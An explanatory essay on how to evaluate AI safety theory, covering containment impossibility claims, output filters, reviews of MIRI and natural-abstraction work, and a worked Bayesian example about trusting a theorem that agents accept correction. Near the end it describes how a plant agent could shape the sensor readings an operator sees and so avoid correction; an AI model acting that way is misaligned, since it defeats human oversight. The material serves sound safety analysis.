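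The theorem rules out a single test that gives the right answer for every program, but someone could still prove that a particular program is safe. If a controller's only instruction is to keep the red valve shut, anyone can see that it is safe. A checker can also exist if it is allowed to answer "don't know", and Rice's theorem doesn't limit how often it could give a definite answer about the programs engineers actually write. The title *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* therefore claims more than this kind of proof can show, because engineers might contain one particular system without having a test that works for all of them.

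Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputed the result. He found that Rice's theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, so it may be logically possible to decide whether machines are contained or moral. Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, not how it works. For example, anyone can check whether a program answers within a thousand steps on a given input by running it for a thousand steps.

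*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) has the same gap. It claims to prove, from Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways, and infers that powerful models will be unpredictable. But a system can be unpredictable in detail and still obey a proven limit. For example, even if the plant's computer can run any program, it can't open the red valve while the valve is padlocked shut.

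### Proving one system safe

Melo and colleagues allow that aligned AI may be possible, but argue that engineers should design systems so that the desired property can be proved, instead of training a system first and trying to verify it afterwards. Engineers would start with simple parts that provably have the property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This restriction matters because parts that are safe alone can be unsafe when combined, as the two tank controllers are.

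One of their designs is a filter that uses a "judge" function to accept or reject each output the model proposes, given the input. The filter replaces any rejected output with one the judge accepts. As long as the model and the judge always finish running, every output that leaves the system is one the judge accepts, whatever the model has learned.

This proof is easy, and it applies to trained models. But "aligned" here means only that the judge accepts the output. If the judge in the chemical plant rejects a dangerous command and the filter substitutes "do nothing" while a pipe is already filling the tank, the tank will overflow. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge. The guarantee may also cover only one output at a time. An AI agent calls its model repeatedly, so someone must also prove that the loop ends and that the whole sequence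 of actions is acceptable.

The paper is wrong to claim that alignment becomes decidable whenever a system is sure to halt. It does become decidable if there is a fixed limit on the number of steps, because the program can then read only a limited amount of input, and a checker could in principle try every case. But a program can be sure to halt on every input without having such a limit. For example, a controller could receive a number n, simulate X for n steps, and open the red valve only if X has halted by then. This controller always halts, but it is safe for every n only if X never halts, so a checker for such controllers would again solve the halting problem. Several of Melo and colleagues' designs include a fixed limit, such as a step counter, so the mistake affects their general claim more than these designs.

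Real computers have finite memory, so in theory someone could check everything a given machine might do. Melo and colleagues reply that this would take a much larger computer, which would itself need checking. But as with the 2SAT puzzles, nobody has to try every case, because a short argument shows that the filter's output passes the judge whatever the input.

### An impossibility argument without a theorem

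Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, argues that nobody can keep sufficiently advanced AI safe, however it is built. Remmelt Ellen presented the argument in *The Control Problem*, a 2023 forum post. It begins with machines that can maintain and replace their own parts. The parts and code vary, and the variants that help keep themselves in existence last. Over time, the machines therefore change their surroundings to suit their needs. The key claim, as a comment on the post summarises it, is that machines need a different environment from humans. For instance, factories make computer chips in conditions that would kill a person. Landry argues that no control system could predict and correct enough of these changes to keep the world habitable for us.

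Ellen points out that researchers have spent many years on problems that turned out to be unsolvable, and that nobody has proved people can control advanced AI. These are good reasons to ask whether control is possible, but they aren't evidence that it's impossible.

An impossibility proof would need definitions of "control" and "enough", and a formal statement linking them. Suppose, for example, that each harmful change leads to R more in the next generation of machines, and people undo a fraction c of them. Harmful changes multiply if R(1 − c) is greater than 1, and die out if it is less than 1. If R is 2, they spread when people undo 40 per cent of them (2 × 0.6 = 1.2) and die out when people undo 60 per cent (2 × 0.4 = 0.8). The difference between what chips and people need makes harmful changes plausible, but it doesn't show that c must always be too low. Landry also appeals to Rice's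 theorem, but that can't show it either, because the theorem leaves open whether people can control a particular system. Even a sympathetic commenter on *The Control Problem* conceded that his answers about the theorem needed more explanation.

Supporters replied that a toy model would leave out too much and that a complete formal version would be very hard to follow, as Gödel's proof was for most mathematicians. That may be true, but specialists could check Gödel's proof because he had stated exactly what he was proving. One critic, who admitted to reading Landry's writing only lightly, predicted that the entire scientific community would probably regard it as crankery. This prediction is weak evidence because the critic had not worked through the argument. The critic's better objection was that anyone who claims to have a proof must state it clearly enough for others to check.

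Landry has since worked with the researcher Anders Sandberg on a mathematical model of why advanced AI might be uncontainable. After reading their research proposal, the same critic no longer expected crankery from the collaboration, but did expect a result roughly like Rice's theorem, with premises too strong to reveal much about real AI.

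## How has unreviewed AI safety theory been checked?

Landry's supporters and critics argued in forum comments, which are the only review that much AI safety theory gets. Researchers post results on arXiv or on sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where other users can reply. In a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, Pablo (2022) quotes the forum's founders as saying that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that an online forum could review work much faster and more comprehensively.

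Forum review is faster than formal peer review, but the founders of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for the field, argue that it is very uneven. They say a few popular papers get deep scrutiny, while experts often never look closely at the rest. They also think that traditional journals don't know the field's literature and that machine-learning conferences rush their reviewers.

Few people are qualified to review this work, because a single paper may draw on learning theory, game theory and philosophy, and the field has hardly any settled conventions. The people who can check a proof may not be the ones who know why the author wanted the theorem. So when a reviewer praises or dismisses a paper, a reader needs to know whether the reviewer was judging its correctness, difficulty or relevance to safety.

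### MIRI's five results

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, was one of the first organisations to study the risks of advanced AI. By 2016 it worked mainly on agent foundations, mathematical research on idealised reasoning and decision-making that aims to help people understand advanced AI. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy was considering giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, but found its research very hard to assess. MIRI was outside mainstream academia, and its work often didn't fit any academic field.

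So Open Philanthropy organised its own review. MIRI submitted five recent results it thought particularly noteworthy, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Four of the five were written up. Each of these had two reviewers from among Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and one or two from an outside group of seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The fifth result, on "logical induction", was still confidential, and MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, who both reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research and how it might make AI safer.

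Open Philanthropy asked the outsiders and the advisers different questions, according to an email that Soares (2016) reproduces in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. It asked the outsiders whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and what they added to the theory of reasoning. It asked the advisers how much progress the results made on MIRI's own problems and whether more results like them would reduce the risks from AI.

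An outside reviewer found gaps in a proof in "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", a paper about a program that makes predictions and may wait any length of time to learn whether they were right. Among other problems, the proof took an inequality that holds for any fixed number and applied it to a random number, which is not valid. For example, if you toss three coins, the chance of getting at least three heads is 1/8. But if you replace "three" with the number of heads you actually get, the chance of getting at least that many is 1. The reviewer could not confirm the main theorem but suspected that the authors could repair the proof with considerable effort. Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and one of the authors posted clarifications on two of the disputed points.

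On difficulty, Open Philanthropy called the reviewed work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", a paper on how a proof assistant can reason about itself. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

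The advisers' doubts about relevance were more damaging. They generally did not think solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for making AI safe, and they agreed the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion on relevance tentative. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the larger grant, partly because its judgement might be wrong and partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the problem early. Companies have since built the most capable AI systems with deep learning, so the advisers' doubts look better founded now than they did in 2016.

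### Predicting a bad review

Before the reviews began, Soares estimated how the outside reviewers would respond to each paper.

| Paper | Favourable | Middling | Unfavourable | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Not much impressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | 57% | 35% | Gaps in the proof, and little that was new |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed opinions |
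| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive |

He was roughly right about three of them. He was wrong about the proof-assistant paper, which he had given only a 10 per cent chance of a favourable review. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone said the result in "Asymptotic Convergence" was incorrect. The reviewer did not say it was incorrect, but did say the proof had not established it.

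MIRI expected a cool reception whether or not it had made real progress. If it was right, the reviews were weak evidence about the value of its research. Suppose a reader starts with a credence of 0.5 that "Inductive Coherence" is important. She accepts Soares's figure of 20 per cent for the chance of a favourable review if the paper is important, and puts the chance at 5 per cent if it isn't. A review that isn't favourable then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.95, or 0.84, and lowers her credence only to 0.46. A favourable review would have raised it to 0.8.

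But this reasoning can protect any research group from criticism. One critic wrote on a forum that Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and that it was hard to imagine a fairer hearing. The critic thought that if MIRI couldn't convince someone like Dewey in 100 hours, the most likely explanation was that the research was not very good.

Soares accepted many of the technical criticisms. He agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was compelling on its own, and said that MIRI cared about how the two fitted together. He thought the real disagreement was about two other questions, which reviewers could not settle by checking proofs: how hard it would be to make very capable AI safe without a principled theory of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change what kind of AI people built first.

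He also took the blame for some of the confusion. Partway through the process, Dewey wrote down his understanding of MIRI's ideas, and Soares found that many of them had come across quite differently from what was meant. A reviewer can avoid some of this confusion by sending the author a short restatement of the claim before judging it. The computer scientist could do the same with her preprint's definition of "safe".

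In 2017 Dewey published his own estimate of about a 10 per cent chance that this kind of research, if it reached maturity, would significantly help people build safe AI. One of his reasons was that few AI researchers had become strong advocates of it. He knew this sort of evidence could mislead. He believed MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of rational choice, was a very significant step forward for philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up.

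### Logical induction

The confidential result grew out of the two papers that had failed to impress. Both were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet had time to prove or disprove. "Inductive Coherence" made the probabilities consistent with logic, so that if two statements can't both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1. "Asymptotic Convergence" made them reflect patterns. For instance, someone who has seen many digits of π and can't quickly calculate a much later one should give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10 per cent. The simplest ways to do these two things turned out to be incompatible.

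Logical induction achieves both. The algorithm prices mathematical statements as a prediction market would, with tickets that pay $1 if someone proves the statement. Scott Garrabrant and his co-authors showed how to set the prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the algorithm always charged 30 cents for a ticket on a distant digit of π being 5. A trader could sell tickets on one digit after another, pay out on about one in ten, and make an average of 20 cents a ticket forever. To prevent this, the algorithm has to move the price towards 10 cents.

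MIRI released the full logical induction paper in September 2016, and a shorter version passed peer review at a conference on rationality and knowledge the next year. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant, $3.75 million over three years. It explained that a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed the logical induction work very positively. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but the review had strengthened the case that the research might be extremely valuable.

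A good review of a strong result therefore did what the earlier papers could not, but it did not remove the doubts about relevance. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees concern the long run. An adviser had already raised the long-run objection to "Inductive Coherence", pointing out that a system could satisfy the paper's definition and still treat an unproved statement as certain, as long as it eventually corrected itself. A safety theorem about an agent's long-run fraction of unsafe actions has the same weakness.

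### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth published most of his theory in a series of forum posts. Other researchers checked it on their own initiative, whereas a funder had backed MIRI's reviewers. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds, including AI systems, come to use much the same high-level concepts. If he is right, people may be able to find familiar concepts inside an AI system, which would make the system easier to understand and control.

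Wentworth suggests that these shared concepts come from information that the world repeats in many places. You can estimate how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but you can't work out the path of one atom from the atoms on the other side. His "telephone theorem" applies to information passed along a chain, with each link relying only on the one before. In the limit, the only information left about the start is what the links pass on perfectly. For example, a line of people might pass on whether a door is locked and whether a light is on. Everyone repeats the fact about the door correctly, but each person has a 10 per cent chance of reversing the fact about the light. The message about the light is right about 55 per cent of the time after ten people and about 51 per cent after twenty, hardly better than a guess, and if the line never ends, only the fact about the door survives.

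Wentworth sketched the proofs of this theorem and a related one in fairly close detail, but nobody wrote them out in full for about a year and a half. In 2023 Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner did so, leaving only some technical conditions to settle for the related theorem. They also met Wentworth, showed him a draft, and split his programme into nine claims so that readers could see which ones the theorems supported.

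Part of their work was checking correctness, and the telephone theorem held up. Wentworth had also mentioned a proof that would have connected the related theorem to his account of abstractions, but he told them it was wrong. He thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the statement itself was false. Several other claims still had only rough proof sketches.

Most of Lang, Chan and Jenner's criticisms concerned what the theorems showed about real minds. The telephone theorem applies only at an infinite distance, but people use concepts at ordinary distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to people near it, but not to people extremely far away. Wentworth had also written that a key claim, that a few numbers can summarise distant parts of the world, was basically proven. They replied that the theorems did not cover how many numbers such a summary would need.

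The answer can also depend on how we describe the world. Suppose two particles are either at positions 9 and 11 or at −9 and −11, in either order, and all four arrangements are equally likely. If you know where one particle is, you know where the other is, so the two positions repeat the same information. But you could describe the pair by its midpoint, which is 10 or −10, and by which particle is on the right. Knowing the midpoint tells you nothing about the order, so this description repeats no information. Anyone who identifies concepts with repeated information has to explain which description to use.

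Wentworth's theorems measured how much information two systems share, but not how easily one system could translate the other's information. Two minds may have the same information and still be unable to understand each other. For example, the product of two huge primes determines both primes, but finding them from the product may take far too long.

Wentworth agreed with much of this, including the objections about translation and infinite distance, and admitted that he had been overexcited when he made the claim about summaries. He disagreed about the choice of description, arguing that physics favours descriptions that keep distant places separate. Jenner doubted that this was enough, since physicists often use midpoints themselves. Wentworth also defended his informal style, because he wanted to find the right definitions quickly and thought that formalising the wrong ones would waste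 time. That is a reasonable way to do research, but a reader who sees the word "theorem" in a post may assume that somebody has already formalised the result.

### A second reviewer

Nate Soares published a separate review in 2023. He had once pursued a similar idea at MIRI, and he had questioned Wentworth for about 36 hours during a delayed journey. He examined a theorem about repeated information and did not particularly doubt that it was true. But when he tried to test it on small cases, he learned that it needed infinitely many variables, and he could not find a version that worked for a finite number. He objected that the theorem could not explain the concept of a window, because the world has only finitely many windows.

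Soares had studied the work the year before, so he probably reached this objection independently of Lang, Chan and Jenner, which makes their agreement stronger evidence. Wentworth later said he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite cases.

Soares also tested one of Wentworth's arguments with a small example. Wentworth had argued that a market can turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose Alice and Bob are offered a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and then a second deal with the amounts swapped. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, although both deals together would leave each of them $2 better off. Soares replied that sensible traders would arrange a side payment. If Bob gives Alice $2 after the first deal, each of them gains $1. This example changed Wentworth's mind, but Soares had needed several attempts to make the point because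 he first put it abstractly. Readers then noticed that Soares had mixed up the names in his written example, and they had to tell him again when his first correction didn't fix it.

Non-specialists could have followed the whole exchange about Alice and Bob, but hardly any could have checked the theorem about repeated information. Soares complained that readers might trust Wentworth's plain-English claims because they assumed the mathematics supported them. One commenter did not feel misled and had always understood that the mathematics was only suggestive, but this commenter asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two. People who had only read the posts had not had those conversations.

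The criticism influenced later research, or at least anticipated it. In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell released a preprint on when one agent can translate its concepts into another's. Its theorems still work if their conditions hold only approximately. This addresses part of the objection about ideal limits, but only experiments can show whether real AI systems meet the conditions. Looking back on the 2023 post, Jenner stood by its criticisms but thought it had been less useful than he had hoped, because people were discussing natural abstractions much less.

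### A journal for alignment research

Lang, Chan, Jenner and Soares did a great deal of unpaid work on a theory that interested them. An author with a less popular theory might never find such readers. *The Alignment Journal* pays reviewers, and it opened to submissions in October 2026, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal. That month, its website listed as under review a paper about how people can safely let AI agents approve the actions of other agents.

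Eight senior editors make the journal's scholarly decisions. One of them is Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote the "Optimal Predictors" draft that divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers. The journal also has seven advisers, including Paul Christiano, Scott Aaronson and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. The advisers do not normally handle papers, so their involvement shows that the journal has serious support but is not evidence that any particular theorem is right.

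The Alignment Journal judges papers by three criteria, which separate some of the questions that became tangled in the MIRI review:

- Correctness: the proofs must be right, and the authors must state serious caveats prominently, for example in the abstract.
- Insight: the paper must improve our principled understanding of intelligent systems.
- Value: for at least some alignment researchers, it should be the most valuable thing to read now.

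The list doesn't include difficulty, so an easy theorem can be accepted if it is correct and useful, and acceptance isn't a sign that the mathematics is impressive. An abstract that describes a bound on the fraction of unsafe actions as "eventually becomes safe" would also break the rule about caveats.

Authors must normally post their paper on arXiv or another standard preprint server, not just on a forum, before submitting it. The journal also invites counterexamples, refutations of published results, and accounts of failed attempts to formalise an argument, as long as the author can explain why the attempt failed. Few journals reward this kind of work, which Wentworth's theory needed.

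### What the reviewers publish

The Alignment Journal will publish each accepted paper with a summary by one of the paper's reviewers, in addition to the authors' abstract. The journal's founders tried this with the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, and the journal has published three of the results.

One paper was about whether an agent that follows updateless decision theory, a theory of rational choice, would ever want to rewrite itself. In the abstract, the author called earlier proofs not entirely satisfying because they relied on strong assumptions. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that the new theorems also relied on strong assumptions, and that readers who wanted surprising mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. Another paper offered a mathematical model of how AI systems acquire general abilities as they grow. According to its abstract, these abilities "emerge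 abruptly" at a certain size. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, explained that the model only calculates how a system of a given size would best divide its capacity among different skills. Nothing in the model learns, and it leaves out training and the supply of data. The third paper was about neural networks with random settings, and its reviewer called the main result a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known work.

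These summaries are very helpful for judging a paper's difficulty and relevance, but less helpful for judging its correctness, because no reviewer states in them which proofs he or she worked through. The founders asked reviewers for caveats, strengths, weaknesses and links to earlier work, but not for a list of the steps they checked. A reader has to infer from the paper's acceptance that somebody checked the proofs. Reviewers may sign their summaries, though, and a reader can ask those who do what they checked.

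If the authors object to the summary and can't persuade the reviewers or editors to change it, they can withdraw the paper, and the journal then publishes nothing. The journal also doesn't plan to publish summaries of rejected papers. Because it lists papers under review, an outsider may notice that one has disappeared, but she won't know whether a reviewer found a fatal error or thought the paper wasn't valuable enough.

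The founders proposed, as a starting point, paying reviewers $100 plus $20 a page, and twice as much for an excellent review. A reviewer of the computer scientist's 60-page preprint would earn $1,300, or $2,600 for excellent work, before bonuses for speed and for writing the summary. The payments should make it easier to find someone willing to read page 31, but they won't help if nobody has the expertise to review it.

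The Alignment Journal hopes to use AI models to find reviewers in neighbouring fields whom its editors don't know. It also plans to use models to flag errors that an editor can check before sending a paper to reviewers. Authors and reviewers may use AI as they like, but remain responsible for what they submit. The journal cites a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, which gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, especially for spotting technical errors. But the AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance. So a model may be more useful for checking a safety theorem's proof than for deciding whether the theorem matters.

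### Forums and public evaluations

The Unjournal commissions independent evaluations of research and publishes them, according to its *Research candidates for evaluation*. Readers can therefore see the evaluators' criticisms in full. The Alignment Journal instead publishes a summary and keeps its review discussions confidential, because its founders think that reviewers are more honest in private and that public arguments make authors defensive.

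| | Who reads the work | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | Anyone who is interested, usually unpaid | All the comments and the author's replies |
| Alignment Journal | Paid reviewers chosen by editors | A reviewer's summary, if the journal accepts the paper |
| The Unjournal | Paid evaluators | The evaluations themselves |

The Unjournal also compared human evaluations of between 33 and 45 papers with evaluations by AI models. In early results, the strongest models' overall ratings agreed with the human ratings about as well as the human ratings agreed with each other. These figures are very uncertain because the sample was so small. Agreement on an overall rating doesn't show that a model would find a wrong step in a proof.

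The Unjournal concentrates on economics, social science and policy, including AI governance, so it probably wouldn't review a theorem about learning agents. The computer scientist could suggest that the preprint's author submit it to the Alignment Journal, but she needs an answer sooner than a journal is likely to provide. She could get a quicker answer by posting a precise question about the lemma on a forum, with her own two-action example, because somebody may well reply to that even if nobody replies to a 60-page paper.

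## How should a reader combine the evidence and decide what to do?

If somebody replies on the forum, the computer scientist will have that reply as evidence, along with specialists' opinions, her own tests and perhaps some Lean code. She then has to combine this evidence and decide what to do.

An invented case shows how she might do this. A second preprint, 40 pages long, claims that a certain class of learning agents will always accept correction, so an operator can count on such an agent to stop when told. Her employer must decide whether to pay a colleague to extend the theorem to teams of agents. It must also decide whether to run the plant with one of these agents and without an override, a separate switch that cuts the agent off from the valves. The preprint, the people, their findings and all numbers without a named source are made up.

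### Choosing a base rate

She first asks how often theorems like this one are true as stated. A useful count is available for a much more selective kind of paper. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) translates the main results of 50 papers from that leading journal into Lean. Seven of the 50 theorems, or 14 per cent, were false as printed because an assumption was missing, usually a trivial one. For example, one of the seven puts an upper limit on a positive number, equal to a multiple of the logarithm of a quantity ℓ. This is impossible when ℓ is 1, because the logarithm is then 0, so the theorem needed the assumption that ℓ is at least 2.

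Other counts are less useful. OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts, or 0.4 per cent, within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), so that rate reflects only the errors found by then. Bianchi and colleagues reported that their AI checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2 per cent of 2,500 published AI papers, but it counted mistakes of every kind, including misprints, which few readers would consider grounds for rejecting a theorem. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used AI to estimate error rates of 3.6 to 13.6 per cent in five areas of mathematics. But the paper gives category theory a rate of 0 per cent in one place and 6.1 per cent in another, and the system's own argument was also wrong for four of the seven Leonhard Euler papers it faulted.

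The *Annals* count would suggest a starting credence of about 0.86 for a refereed theorem by strong authors. This preprint has had no referee and few readers, and "always" is a strong claim, so she starts at 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1.

### Four pieces of evidence

She now multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence.

She starts with the simplest case, an agent that can only continue or stop, and finds that it obeys every correction. As with the first preprint, she guesses that 80 per cent of false theorems would also pass such a test, so the ratio is 1.25.

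A specialist then spends two days on the proof and sends her four pages of notes. He rederived the main inequality and found a misprinted constant. She guesses that he would write such a report for 80 per cent of true theorems and 20 per cent of false ones, a ratio of 4. That is higher than the 1.8 she would give a typical referee, because the notes show what he did. She doesn't go higher because he accepted Lemma 4 without checking it.

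A second specialist reads these notes and writes that she agrees, but she has not opened the preprint. Like the followers of Goldman's guru, she adds no evidence, so her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Finally, the author posts a Lean file that proves Lemma 4 but not the main theorem. The computer scientist thinks that if the theorem is false, there is a one in six chance that the fault lies in Lemma 4, and then the author could not have produced the file. Assuming the author would formalise the lemma whenever he could, the probability of seeing the file is 1 if the theorem is true and 5/6 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1/(5/6) = 1.2.

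| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Credence in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Simplest case | 1.25 | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| First specialist | 4 | 7.5 | 0.88 |
| Second specialist | 1 | 7.5 | 0.88 |
| Lean file for Lemma 4 | 1.2 | 9 | 0.90 |

### Counting the same evidence twice

If she had given the second specialist a ratio of 4 as well, her odds would have reached 36 to 1 and her credence 0.97. Her estimate of the chance that the theorem is false would have fallen from 10 per cent to less than 3, although nobody had checked any more of the proof. If she had also assumed that the Lean file covered the whole theorem and given it a ratio of 20, her odds would have been 600 to 1.

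This kind of double counting is common. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found in experiments that many people treat related reports as if each were new information, so they change their beliefs too much. Hossain and Okui (2024), in *Belief formation under signal correlation*, confirmed that people overvalue strongly correlated signals.

Theorems can depend on one another in the same way. *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) reported that three papers were withdrawn because of a sign error in one of them, which the other two relied on. Anyone who took the three results as support for each other would have counted one calculation three times.

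Before multiplying the ratios, she should write beside each piece of evidence what it relied on. If the Lean file had covered the inequality that the first specialist had already derived, the chance of a fault there would have been much lower than one in six, and the ratio would have been closer to 1.

### From the theorem to the plant

In the preprint, an agent "accepts correction" if it obeys every correction it receives. The theorem also assumes that nothing the agent does can affect whether the operator sends one. But the plant's agent chooses which sensor readings appear on the operator's screen, so it could keep her from noticing a problem that she would have corrected. After tracing the claim from the theorem to the plant, the computer scientist puts the probability that the assumptions fit at 0.3 if the theorem is true. The argument therefore supports the safety conclusion with probability

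0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

The agent might still accept correction for some other reason. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument gives the probability of its conclusion only on the condition that the argument is sound. To get the overall probability, a reader must add the case in which it is not:

P(conclusion) = P(conclusion if sound) × P(sound) + P(conclusion if not sound) × P(not sound)

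Here "sound" means that the theorem is true and its assumptions fit. If she thinks the agent would have a 0.2 chance of accepting correction even if the claim is not sound, her overall probability that it accepts correction is 1 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.73, or about 0.42.

Papers often describe their results inaccurately. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a test of AI models on 717 known faults in 200 mathematics preprints, most of them identified from the authors' later corrections. Almost a third of the faults were overclaims, statements that went further than the paper's results. On average, the 11 models found 53 per cent of the broken proof steps but only 35 per cent of the overclaims in the surrounding text. So an AI review that finds no problems is weaker evidence that a paper describes its theorem accurately than that the proof works.

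### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose that each of the employer's two decisions gains $20,000 if the claim behind it is right and loses $100,000 if it is wrong. The extension would be worth $20,000 more than it costs, unless the theorem is false and a year's work is lost. Leaving out the override saves $20,000, but if the agent resists correction, the employer must shut the plant down to fit one. With p as the probability that the claim is right, relying on it pays, in thousands of dollars, if

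20p − 100(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be more than 100/120, or about 0.83.

Doctors face the same choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's method, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected results. This threshold depends on the stakes. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

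Whether to fund the extension depends only on the theorem. At a probability of 0.9, the expected gain is $18,000 − $10,000 = $8,000, so the employer should fund it. The override decision depends on what the agent does in the plant. At a probability of 0.42, leaving out the override has an expected loss of about $50,000, so the employer should fit it. The computer scientist can consistently believe the theorem and refuse to rely on it in the plant.

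If a missing override could injure somebody, the loss would be far greater. If that loss were $10 million, the threshold would be 0.998, and nothing in the table above could justify a credence that high.

Relying on a claim and ignoring it are not the only choices.

| Action | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Ignore the claim | It has failed a basic test, or nothing she does depends on it |
| Mention it with attribution | Readers should know about it, but her own conclusions don't need it |
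| Build on it provisionally | She could undo the work cheaply if the claim turned out to be wrong |
| Rely on it | Her credence is above the threshold that the stakes set |
| Pay for a check | The result could change her decision, and the expected benefit is more than the fee |

The colleague needs less confidence to build on the theorem provisionally, because less money is lost if the theorem is false. If the colleague starts with the parts of the extension that would be useful anyway, so that a false theorem would waste only $20,000, a credence above 0.5 is enough.

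### When a check is worth its cost

*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states that a medical test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what the doctor does. By this rule, the employer should not pay for a review of the proof to decide about the override. Even if the reviewer confirmed the theorem with certainty, the probability that the plant's agent accepts correction would rise only from 0.42 to 0.44.

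The review could help with the extension. At the rates proposed for the Alignment Journal, an excellent review of 40 pages would cost $1,800. Suppose the reviewer would catch 60 per cent of the errors that the first specialist missed, and would wrongly reject 10 per cent of true theorems. If the employer drops the extension after a rejection, the review has these effects:

- It avoids a $100,000 loss with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which is worth $6,000.
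- It gives up a $20,000 gain with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which costs $1,800.

The net benefit is $4,200, so the review is worth the fee. But a reviewer with the same training and habits as the first specialist would probably miss many of the same errors. If this reviewer caught only 30 per cent of the errors, the benefit would fall to $1,200 and the employer should not pay for the review.

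Before deciding whether to leave out the override, the employer should pay someone to check whether the theorem's assumptions fit. An error-free check by an engineer would be worth up to about $3,100, because there is a 0.3 chance that the assumptions fit, and leaving out the override would then have an expected gain of $10,400. If the engineer wrongly approved 2 per cent of agents that don't fit, the check would be worth about $2,100. If he wrongly approved 10 per cent, it would be worth nothing, because his approval would raise the probability that the assumptions fit only to 0.78, which is below the threshold for leaving out the override.

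Before paying anyone, she can use cheaper checks. *K2-Horizon* describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra found 45 of the 47 serious faults. The model also reported about 15 issues per paper, and the scoring did not penalise false alarms. Litvak did not measure false alarms either.

Suppose the model would wrongly report a serious fault in half of all sound papers. If it misses 5 per cent of serious faults, a report that lists none is 0.5/0.05 = 10 times as likely for a sound paper as for a seriously flawed one, and would raise her credence in the theorem from 0.9 to 0.99. But the faults in the test were mostly ones that authors had found themselves. If the model misses 40 per cent of the harder faults that remain, the ratio is 1.25 and her credence rises only to 0.92.

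She can also ask the author to formalise the main theorem. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) argues that mathematicians who report results obtained with language models have a duty to do this. Someone would still have to read the formal statement closely. When Browning and colleagues had AI models audit their 50 formal statements, the models found mistakes in 11, even though people had written the statements by hand and reviewed them in depth.

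### What to ask a specialist

"Is this paper right?" is a poor question, because a busy specialist can answer it after reading the abstract. The computer scientist should ask about one step, and in a way that lets her check the answer:

> On page 22 of version 2, the proof treats the agent's reward estimates as independent of earlier corrections. Does inequality (7) still hold if they are not? If it fails, could you give the smallest counterexample you can find?

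She should leave out the first specialist's notes until she has the reply. She should also ask what kind of fault any problem is. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026), a system in which AI agents check papers in Lean, classifies faults in a way she can use. If the printed conclusion is false, she should drop it. If a step fails but the conclusion may be true, she can wait for a repair. If the proof needs an assumption that the paper doesn't state, she has to find out whether it holds in the plant.

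Her question to the engineer is about the plant:

> Can anything our agent does change the chance that the operator sends it a correction? If so, please name one such action.

One clear example would show that the theorem doesn't apply to this agent, even if its proof is correct. If the engineer can't think of one, that is weaker evidence that the theorem does apply, and she should ask him how he searched for one.

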